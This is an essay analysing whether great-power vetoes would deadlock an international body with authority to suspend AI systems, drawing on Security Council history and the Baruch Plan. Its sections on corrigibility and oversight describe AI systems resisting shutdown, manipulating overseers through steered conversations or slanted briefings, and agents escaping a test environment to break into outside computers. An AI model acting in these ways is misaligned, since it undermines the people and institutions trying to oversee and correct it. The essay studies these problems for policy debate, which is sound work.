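# Vetoes and deadlock in an international body with authority over advanced AI

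## Why an international AI body might be unable to act

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would create an international body with the authority to stop, change or withdraw AI systems that it judges dangerous. Critics object that such a body would fail when people needed it because great powers, the few states strong enough to defy the rest, would block its decisions. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block most decisions of the UN Security Council in a similar way. The objection combines claims about voting rules, what governments want and who controls the machines, and any of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

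### Corrigible AI and its overseer

A corrigible AI is a system whose builders have designed it to let the people overseeing it stop, change or retrain it. A much-used 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), describes a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Builders have to design this cooperation in because, as *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) points out, a system with a long-term objective will usually get further with it by staying switched on and keeping the objective. For example, software designed to maximise sales can't sell anything once somebody turns it off. A capable system may therefore resist correction without any malice.

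Corrigibility requires more than obeying the off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates two of the original requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it has no incentive to keep people from pressing it. Carey and Everitt also require that the agent not improperly influence the human's decision. They describe a chatbot that might steer a conversation so that the user never tells it to stop, or might open a new chat window after the user does. A model that slanted its briefings to an international council so that delegates left it running would break this requirement even if it obeyed every order.

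*Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) calls it an open research question whether developers can make a system corrigible when it is capable enough to resist. The argument about blocked votes assumes they can, since voting rules matter little if the machine ignores orders.

The overseer is the person or institution whose corrections a corrigible AI accepts. Much of the technical literature gives this role to the system's creators. Soares and colleagues do this, as does *Absolutist AI* (2023), which gives changing the system's objective and shutting it down as examples of correction. But corrigibility doesn't determine who the overseer is. Engineers could build a system to accept corrections from its developer, a national regulator or a council of states, and the international proposals would move at least part of the role to a council.

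The council would then hold correction authority, the recognised power to order someone to pause, alter, retrain or withdraw an AI system. It could order a developer to pause a training run (the long computation that produces a model), withdraw a model already in use so that customers lose access, or retrain a model to change its behaviour before offering it again. It could also approve a restart after any of these. "Recognised" distinguishes this authority from mere ability, such as an intruder's ability to shut down a data centre. The council could have the authority to withdraw a model and still be unable to do so. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once they leave the provider's control.

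### The case for international hands

National governments already use something like this authority. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US directive required the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Users in other countries lost access because of a decision by a government they had not elected, and the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it.

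That government may well have had good reasons, but the international proposals respond to the worry that an overseer could have bad ones. An AI that obeys its overseer is only as safe as the overseer, and making the AI more obedient doesn't change this. A firm in sole charge of a widely used model could retrain it to favour the firm's own business. A state in sole charge could use the model to watch its opponents, or cut off a rival country that had come to depend on it.

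Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue that AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made much the same case at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026. He said that power was moving from states to a few companies and people, and that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to weaponise AI (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

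Rost draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a person is unfree wherever someone else has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily, even if they never do. Rost applies this test to AI systems that would themselves hold public authority, but it can equally be applied to a human overseer. A state that held the only switch for systems everyone relied on would dominate the others even if it never used it. Rost also asks that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override such a system, and that using this power require no more ability than those institutions have. A council of states would be identifiable enough, but it might be unable to reach a decision, and the objection about great powers starts from that possibility.

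### What exists in December 2026

As of December 2026, no international body has correction authority over AI. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too complex, the actors too varied and relations between states too difficult.

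The bodies that governments have since set up mostly study and discuss. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their tasks are to assess evidence and build shared agreement, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). In July 2026, 29 countries, including China and Russia, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The main functions listed by RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, but do not include the power to stop a model.

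The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI and that "we won't allow that to happen" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Days later, in Barbados, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, which he wants in place by next year and backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

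Chesterman and Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with more modest powers than correction authority. It would keep a shared evidence base, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, and help governments that lack the capacity to regulate, but it would not license every model. They would let a coalition of willing states start the agency because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis", and they would not let the United States or China delay its start. They are concerned with paralysis that prevents a body from being founded, whereas the argument below concerns a body that already exists but cannot use its powers.

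### The argument for paralysis

Stated in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An order to stop or change an AI system needs a collective decision by the body's members.
2. Great powers will join the body only if each of them has a veto.
3. In the cases that matter, the great powers' interests diverge.
4. When they diverge, a dissenting veto-holder blocks the order, and no other route can issue it.
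5. Without an order, the AI carries on.

In important cases, the AI therefore carries on regardless of what inspectors have found. This reasoning does not extend to minor cases, and a body paralysed in this way might still do useful work on standards or testing.

The body's design requires it to decide collectively. A different design could, for example, let a chief inspector suspend a model alone.

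The premise about membership concerns bodies that have the power to stop something. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO's voting rule includes no veto. Its Council seeks consensus, but if every effort at that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. China and Russia still joined. A defender of the premise would reply that WAICO cannot halt a Chinese or Russian model, so neither government had much to protect. They would add that founding a stronger body without the great powers would not solve the problem, because it would have no authority over the models those powers host.

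The premise of diverging interests assumes that the systems most worth stopping will tend to be the most capable, which their hosts least want to lose. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way will count a suspension of its best model as a loss of security, however sound the inspectors' case. General rivalry is not enough for the premise, though, which requires governments to disagree about the particular model in front of them. Rivals can agree on particular points. Just before Bessent spoke, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

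The fourth premise is that a single vote against the order can defeat it, which is what a veto does, and that nobody else can give the order. There is no court, second chamber, or official with emergency powers that could do so, and no national regulator willing to act alone.

The last premise concerns the AI itself, and corrigibility does not help here. A corrigible model would accept an order from the council to shut down, but the council has not sent one, so the model keeps following the instructions of the company that runs it.

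The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. This figure is only an illustration, and the premises are probably not independent, since governments that expect to disagree will press harder for a veto. Even if one of the premises were false, the body could still fail for reasons unrelated to its voting rule.

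### The suspension case

Suppose a council of fifteen states, each with one vote, holds correction authority. A company runs an advanced model in data centres in one of those states, a great power (the host). Inspectors report that AI agents built on the model left their test environment and broke into outside computers. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI disclosed a similar incident from July 2026, in which agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The inspectors recommend suspending the model until the company has retrained it. The host's delegate objects, perhaps sincerely and perhaps correctly, that the fault lay in the test environment, that the company has repaired it, and that a suspension would give a rival months to gain ground.

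Several different things could now go wrong, and people tend to call all of them a veto or paralysis.

A formal veto lets one member block a decision by voting against it. If the founding treaty gives the host such a right, the host can defeat a suspension order even when fourteen members vote for it.

An effective veto is the ability to defeat a decision in practice, regardless of the voting rules. For example, under a treaty with no formal veto, the body might vote fourteen to one to order a company to shut down a model. The company's host country could still forbid it to comply and turn inspectors away, leaving the model running. The host could also quietly threaten, before the vote, to withdraw its funding unless enough members abstain to block the order. Even without a seat on the body, the company has an effective veto if only it can carry out the order and it refuses.

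A body is deadlocked on a matter when it can adopt none of the decisions open to it. One blocked vote is not enough. Suppose the host vetoes suspension, and other members then propose a narrower order that cuts off outside customers while testing continues. If the host accepts this order, the council has acted, though less strongly than the inspectors wished. If the host vetoes it too, then proposes a resolution clearing the model, and another veto-holder blocks that, the council has no decision left that it can adopt. The council is not deadlocked if eleven members vote against suspension because they find the evidence weak, since they could have stopped the model and chose not to. Nor is it deadlocked if the host ignores an order that passed, since the council did reach a decision, even though it was not carried out.

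A delay ends when the procedure runs its course, such as when a report arrives or the date of a vote comes, whereas a deadlock lasts until some member changes its position or the members change the rules. For example, the council might wait nine days for a second inspection and then vote to suspend. To anyone whose computers the agents are attacking, those nine days feel the same as deadlock, and they may be long enough for serious harm.

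Whether the model runs during either one depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the body adopts no decision. In the case so far, the model keeps running by default. Now suppose that the suspension did pass, and that two months later the company asks for permission to restart. Without a decision the model stays off, so a rival of the host that holds a veto can keep it off by voting against the restart. A blocked vote now has the opposite effect, even though the council's members and voting rule haven't changed. A treaty could also make "off" the default from the start, for instance by having a company's permission to run a model expire unless the council renews it.

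## How the Security Council veto works and when it blocks action

The argument that vetoes would paralyze an international AI body is based on the example of the UN Security Council. Two of its premises can be tested against the Council's record. The first is that great powers' interests diverge in the cases that matter, and the second is that no one else can order action once a veto-holder objects.

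### What Article 27 requires

The Council has fifteen members: the permanent five and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter each has one vote. Procedural decisions, such as whether to put an item on the agenda, pass with nine votes from any members. Everything else needs nine votes that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Charter never uses the word "veto", but this phrase, which Security Council Report's *The Veto* quotes, creates one. (Security Council Report is an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.)

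A draft also fails if it gets fewer than nine votes, so any seven members, permanent or not, can defeat it by abstaining or voting against. On 30 October 2026 the Council had to decide the future of its 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. A US draft to back Moroccan sovereignty and end the mission won eleven votes, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then won only three votes, with eleven abstentions. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, points out that the United States did not need its veto to stop this one. Neither draft passed, so the mission's mandate ran out the next day. Headlines can blur the difference between a veto and a lack of votes. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian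 UNSC resolution on Iran war* concerns a draft that won four votes and would have failed without a veto.

In practice, the Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although "concurring", read literally, suggests that all five must vote yes. In February 2025 it adopted a resolution on the war in Ukraine with France and the United Kingdom abstaining, and in November it adopted one on Gaza with China and Russia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Abstaining lets a government put its objections on record without blocking the decision. In the suspension case, the host could abstain and let the order pass without endorsing it.

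Article 27 also slightly limits a state's right to judge its own case. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement. This duty does not apply to Chapter VII, under which the Council imposes sanctions or authorises force, and members have seldom insisted on it even where it does apply. The Security Council veto list from the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library includes two vetoes that Russia cast in 2022 on drafts about its own war in Ukraine.

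An AI treaty could close this gap by barring a host state from voting on the suspension of its own model. That would help only if no other veto-holder took the host's side. When the United States vetoes a draft resolution on Gaza, it protects Israel, so requiring the parties to the dispute to abstain would probably not affect its vote.

### Vetoes and resolutions since 1946

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2025) counts 318 vetoes on 264 proposals up to 18 September 2025. Vetoes outnumber proposals because permanent members sometimes veto the same proposal together.

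| Permanent member | Before 1990 | Since 1990 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 114 | 41 | 155 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| All five | 232 | 86 | 318 |

Sixty of these vetoes kept applicants out of the UN, and the Soviet Union cast 51 of them. About a third of the Soviet and Russian total therefore blocked new members rather than Council action in a crisis. Holding a veto does not by itself make a state obstructive. France and the United Kingdom last used theirs in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution on Panama.

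Vetoes blocked at least three more drafts in 2026. On 7 April, China and Russia vetoed a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz (Reuters, *China and Russia veto U.N. resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping*, 2026). On 17 September, they vetoed another on expert monitoring of sanctions against Iran (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). In October, Russia vetoed a draft on Western Sahara. The table below lists recent vetoes alongside the resolutions that the Council adopted.

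| Year | Resolutions adopted | Draft resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57 | 1 |
| 2022 | 54 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 5 |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 |
| 2025 | 44 | 2, plus 2 amendments |
| 2026 | 18 by 29 September | at least 3 by 30 October |

From 2021 to 2025, the Council adopted 251 resolutions, and vetoes blocked 19 drafts, or about one for every thirteen adopted. The number adopted fell every year, and 2026 looks lower still. Judging by the numbering of resolutions, the Council had adopted 18 by the end of September 2026, compared with about 26 by the same point in 2025.

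Many of the resolutions that pass continue something the Council has already agreed. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions* summarises fifteen from 2026, of which thirteen extend an existing mission, set of sanctions or reporting requirement. An order to suspend an AI model would be a new and coercive decision, so the overall rate of adoption probably overstates its chances of passing.

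### Blocking that the count misses

Vetoes fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2021, according to a United Nations summary of the Council's practice, but members also agreed less often. The Council adopted 44 resolutions, the fewest since 1991, and only 61.4% of them were unanimous, compared with 83.9% between 2014 and 2023. Security Council Report found that press statements, which need every member's agreement, fell to 34, from an average of nearly 88 a year between 2013 and 2022.

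Some drafts never reach a vote. Wang (2025), in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, describes permanent members privately telling drafters that they will veto a text, which is then dropped. Wang, who heads a Chinese think tank, wants to curb the veto and so has a reason to stress its hidden effects, but Myanmar is a clear example. For several months in 2025, some Council members sought a resolution or formal statement on its civil war. They failed largely because China and Russia resisted, though neither cast a recorded veto. Myanmar's delegate later complained to the General Assembly of "de facto vetoes", according to the United Nations account of the debate.

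The threat of a veto can also weaken a resolution before it reaches a vote. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran restricted passage through the Strait of Hormuz, which usually carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Gulf states first proposed a resolution under Chapter VII allowing "all necessary means" to reopen it, which would have authorised force. France, China and Russia were among those that objected, and the drafters removed the language, according to Dunya News' *UN fails to pass Bahrain-led measure on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Ada Derana's *Russia and China veto UN Security Council vote on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes an intermediate version that authorised "all defensive means necessary" and a final one that only encouraged states to coordinate their defensive efforts. China and Russia still vetoed the final version. If they had abstained,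 the statistics would have counted the resolution as a success without recording how much it had been weakened.

Members can also stop work without any vote in the Council. By September 2026 they had not agreed on who would chair its committees that year, which left the Iran sanctions committee unable to work. China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor the sanctions, diplomats told The National, so the panel was not operating even before they vetoed its extension. A body that oversees AI would have similar weak points, such as the appointment of its inspectors.

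The number of vetoes can also exaggerate how much the veto blocks. Russia and China urged the United States not to put the Iran panel to a vote, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), and Russia's ambassador complained that Washington had chosen confrontation. A sponsor that expects to lose may still want its opponents to veto in public, which adds to the count without changing what the Council was able to do.

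### North Korea under the same rule

Votes on sanctions against North Korea allow a closer test of whether great powers' interests diverge, because the subject and the voting rule stayed the same while the result changed. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. From then until 2017, the Council voted unanimously to impose sanctions and repeatedly tighten them. China, North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner, could have vetoed any of these decisions.

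In 2017, the same governments that could not agree on Syria still agreed to put more pressure on North Korea, so general goodwill doesn't explain that agreement. The Council had more vetoes that year than in any year since 1988, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics*. Russia vetoed five drafts on the Middle East, one of them together with China.

Their agreement later broke down. On 26 May 2022 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have tightened the sanctions again. On 28 March 2024 Russia alone vetoed an extension of the expert panel monitoring them, which ended 14 years of UN monitoring. The sanctions themselves stayed in force because, unlike the panel, they did not need regular renewal. Several states, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, then set up a monitoring team outside the UN.

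Russia's stake had changed by then. The British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, has accused Russia of helping North Korea evade sanctions and of receiving North Korean ballistic missiles for its war in Ukraine. If she is right, the experts were investigating Russia's own conduct. Her accusation comes from an opponent of Russia, and it does not explain why China joined the 2022 veto. Worsening relations between the great powers after Russia's invasion of Ukraine must also have played some part. But relations were bad on every subject, and the Council still kept renewing other sanctions, including those on Libya and the Central African Republic in 2026.

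Great powers can agree when the stakes are high, as they did for eleven years about a hostile state's nuclear weapons. But a council that can act today may be unable to act after its members' alliances change, even if its rules stay the same.

### Resolution 1540, Ukraine and Gaza

The Council has also agreed on rules that bind every state. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, forbids states to help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such groups acquiring them. None of the permanent five wanted terrorists to have these weapons. The resolution did not target any country that one of them might want to protect, and it did not restrict their own arsenals.

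Russia used its veto to block draft resolutions on Ukraine that named it, on 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion began, and again that September. The Council did not adopt a substantive resolution on the war until February 2025, when it passed a short US text calling for a swift end to the fighting (Security Council Report, *In Hindsights*). European members tried to add a commitment to Ukraine's territorial integrity, but Russia vetoed the amendment.

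The United States vetoed six draft resolutions on Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. The ten elected members jointly wrote the last two, each of which won fourteen of the fifteen votes. China and Russia vetoed two other drafts in the same period. Yet the Council demanded a ceasefire for Ramadan in 2024, and in November 2025 it endorsed an American peace plan and authorised an international force for the territory.

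The Council therefore adopted resolutions on both wars, but only ones that the permanent member with most at stake would accept. For AI, this suggests that general rules have better prospects than orders about particular systems. A council with vetoes might well agree that every state must keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A resolution suspending a named model that runs in a permanent member's data centres would be much more like the drafts on Ukraine that Russia vetoed.

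### Ways round a veto

When a veto stops the Council, supporters of a draft can turn to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and nobody has a veto. In 1950 the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" procedure for this purpose. If disagreement among the permanent five prevents the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet at short notice and recommend collective measures, including the use of armed force. The Council can call the meeting itself, and a permanent member cannot veto that decision because it is procedural.

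Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show what a recommendation can and can't achieve. On 30 October, France and the United Kingdom vetoed two drafts on the fighting in Egypt, where they were about to intervene to regain control of the Suez Canal. The Assembly met in emergency session and created the UN's first peacekeeping force, which went in with Egypt's consent. Wang credits it with getting past a deadlocked Council and bringing peace. A few days later, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on Hungary, where its troops were crushing an uprising. The Assembly again met in emergency session and called for a withdrawal, but the troops stayed. The outcomes differed because of outside pressure. Both superpowers opposed France and the United Kingdom, and the United States used its financial power to push them out of Egypt, while no state was willing to risk comparable pressure on Moscow.

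The Assembly met again in this way after Russia's veto of February 2022 and demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not. Under Uniting for Peace the Assembly can recommend sanctions, which willing states may then impose, and it can send a mission to a country that agrees to receive one. Unlike the Council, it cannot order a state to stop what it is doing. An AI body with a similar procedure could recommend suspending a model, and governments that agreed could stop their own agencies from using it, but the host would have no duty to switch it off.

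Since April 2022, a newer but weaker rule has required the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto and invite the vetoing state to speak first. The Rio Times notes that this debate cannot overturn the veto. On 1 October 2026 the Assembly discussed the veto on the Iran panel. China's delegate blamed the dispute on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, while other delegates argued for keeping the experts. The Assembly's president said that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Russia likewise defended its veto on Western Sahara in November, ten days after the mission's mandate lapsed, according to Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026).

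The rule may make vetoes more embarrassing, but it has not clearly made them rarer. The number of vetoed drafts rose from four in 2022 to seven in 2024, though it might have risen more without the debates.

France and Mexico have proposed that the five permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. More than 120 states support a code of conduct that asks the five not to use it in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Neither proposal would cover most orders to stop an AI system.

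Wang would go further and let other states override a veto. The Council would grow to 21 members, and a draft would pass despite one permanent member's veto if 15 Council members and two-thirds of the General Assembly supported it. Two permanent members voting together could still block it. Only one permanent member vetoed 16 of the 19 drafts blocked between 2021 and 2025, so the change might have let some of them pass. But a government that could no longer block a draft alone would have a reason to seek a partner. China and Russia have already acted together on two of the three drafts vetoed in 2026.

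Changing the veto would require amending the Charter, and all five permanent members must ratify any amendment, so each can block the loss of its own veto. At a conference on 1 December 2026, the speaker of Ukraine's parliament again called for an end to Russia's veto. Roman Popadiuk of the Diplomacy Center Foundation replied in effect that reform would mean scrapping the Charter and starting over, according to Voice of America's *Україна знову закликає позбавити Росію права вето в Радбезі ООН*. The founders of an AI body would be writing a new charter, so they could include a veto override from the start, if the great powers were willing to join on those terms.

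### Whose interests are at stake

Permanent members have used the veto most consistently to protect their own military operations. The Soviet Union did so over Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, the United States over Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, and Russia over Ukraine. The Council did not order the permanent member to withdraw in any of these cases.

They protect their partners less reliably. In March 2026 China and Russia abstained on a resolution demanding that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours, and it passed by 13 votes to none. A month later they vetoed the much milder text on shipping. They may have been willing to accept a demand that nobody would enforce, but not a text that might help Iran's opponents organise against it.

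A permanent member can also lose its stake in a conflict. Russia vetoed many draft resolutions on Syria during the civil war, but the government it had supported fell in December 2024. Security Council Report found that Syria then became one of the few subjects on which the Council showed considerable unity.

The Council can therefore act in general, but its record is worst in cases like a suspension order, where the host would hold a veto and the order would concern a valuable system inside its own borders. The host's interests would probably diverge from those of other members unless it also feared the model. Resolution 1540 passed because all five permanent members saw a danger to themselves, and even the host might see a model that had escaped its developer's control as a danger to itself. If the model were still under control and gave the host an advantage over its rivals, inspectors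 would probably find it much harder to persuade the host not to veto the order.

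## Why great powers insist on a veto

The second premise of the argument for paralysis is that great powers will join a body with correction authority only if each has a veto. Governments came close to testing this in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy in which no member could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused, but this doesn't prove the premise, because the Soviet Union had several other reasons to refuse, as did many Americans.

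### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs, though the Soviet Union was trying to build them. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the US delegate, presented the American proposal on 14 June. He had adapted it from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts had drafted for the State Department that spring.

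In a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would also survey the world's uranium and thorium, and it alone could research atomic explosives. Baruch thought ownership would make inspection easier because, if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to work out what it was for.

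Baruch then said he wanted the treaty to fix penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. But under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy, and he didn't specify in his speech what majority would decide instead.

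Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the plan for lessons about AI and similar technologies. They point out that a survey of Soviet resources would have come first, so the United States could have learned where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and then abandoned the process, having given up very little. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

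Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a draft convention that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, which in practice meant the United States would disarm before a system of control existed. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would share scientific information and oversee the agreement, and the veto would still apply. Gromyko said the veto should stay "in any circumstances", according to the Press's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946).

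The Soviet position softened a little that autumn, when Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov accepted that the inspecting bodies could make everyday decisions by majority vote. After that, the dispute over the veto was about who could order punishment once inspectors had found a violation.

Peter Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, wrote that on 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's veto clause by ten votes to none. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China voted in favour, along with Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

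Their abstentions did not stop the report from going to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The Soviet Union also could not have been bound by any treaty it chose not to sign. In March 1947 the Council asked the commission for a second report, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The governments never agreed on a plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

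### Did the veto clause sink the plan?

Some observers of the negotiations thought the veto was the main obstacle. On the day of Baruch's speech, delegates were already privately calling the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. French, Dutch and Australian delegates later tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement looked more likely, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. By December, Kihss described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement among the twelve countries. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* also gives Soviet unwillingness to give up the veto as a reason for the abstention.

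Zaidi and Dafoe conclude instead that failure was "overdetermined", meaning the plan would probably have failed even without some of the things that went wrong. They think Baruch's fixation on the veto was a mistake because the veto was "strategically irrelevant". Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann had argued much the same in 1946. If a great power broke the treaty and began building bombs, no vote in the Security Council could stop the other members from responding as they liked, including by going to war, and abolishing the veto would not make unwilling members fight.

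Inspection was a more serious obstacle. The United States wanted enough access to be sure nobody was building a bomb in secret. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors with that much access would also find targets for an American attack, and Stalin opposed letting foreign missions work in the country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both governments. A later summary by Time likewise blames the plan's failure on the Soviet objection that inspection was incompatible with national security, and does not mention a Soviet objection to losing the veto.

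The two sides also disagreed about the order of the steps. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process, while the US government would not disarm on the basis of a promise. A compromise on the veto would have resolved neither objection.

Stalin may not have wanted a deal. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The US Department of Energy's history, OSTI's *international control*, calls the UN talks a debate "in name only". It reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government had no interest in the American proposals. Holloway's documents show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations carefully. But according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they did not necessarily believe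 that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

American support was weak too. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, and they expected the United States to be the only country that had it for years. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Historians disagree about how early this began. Most of those Zaidi and Dafoe cite think Baruch hardened the earlier plan to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, or to make his own mark on it. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch meant his version as propaganda from the start.

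Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union would still have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs. This is a judgement about one case, though, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

The clause still mattered to the Soviet Union, even if it could not have changed who won a war. A vote to punish the Soviet Union would have made an attack on it look lawful, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that Baruch's penalties included a possible atomic attack. The Soviet government also expected to lose such votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, predicted that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. The ten-to-none vote in December suggests that he had reason to worry.

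The United States was offering to give up its own veto too, but it had little to fear while its friends made up most of the majority. The Soviet Union didn't insist on a veto over inspectors' routine decisions. So the record supports a narrower version of the premise, that a great power will insist on a veto over punishment when it expects other members to outvote it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to survive an attack and strike back, whereas nobody can yet see where better AI stops being useful. That would make a great power even less willing to let others halt its models. But they also think the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do and had more directly opposed interests.

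### The case for the veto

Gromyko defended the veto on 14 February 1947, according to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said that violators must be punished and that the Council had the means to do it, but that it had to act within the Charter, which required the five great powers to agree. He argued that dropping this rule would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the most likely violators, and would spread suspicion among the governments whose cooperation kept the peace. He said only naive people would believe that a great power might use its veto to protect a violator.

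The last of these claims looks weaker now, because permanent members have repeatedly used the veto to protect their own military operations. Gromyko's complaint about suspicion is also weak, since he had accepted inspection, and every inspection system assumes that a member might cheat. But defenders of the veto have better arguments, some of which would be stronger for an AI body.

One argument for the veto is that it keeps great powers inside the body. In February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, adopted a report rejecting Japan's claims in Manchuria, which Japan had occupied. Japan cast the only vote against the report but, as a party to the dispute, could not block it. A month later it announced that it was leaving the League. A defender of the veto would say that a council that outvoted the United States or China on AI could expect that country to leave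 too, and that its inspectors would then lose access to the models that most worried the council. A member that blocks one order may still admit inspectors, report accidents and accept the next order.

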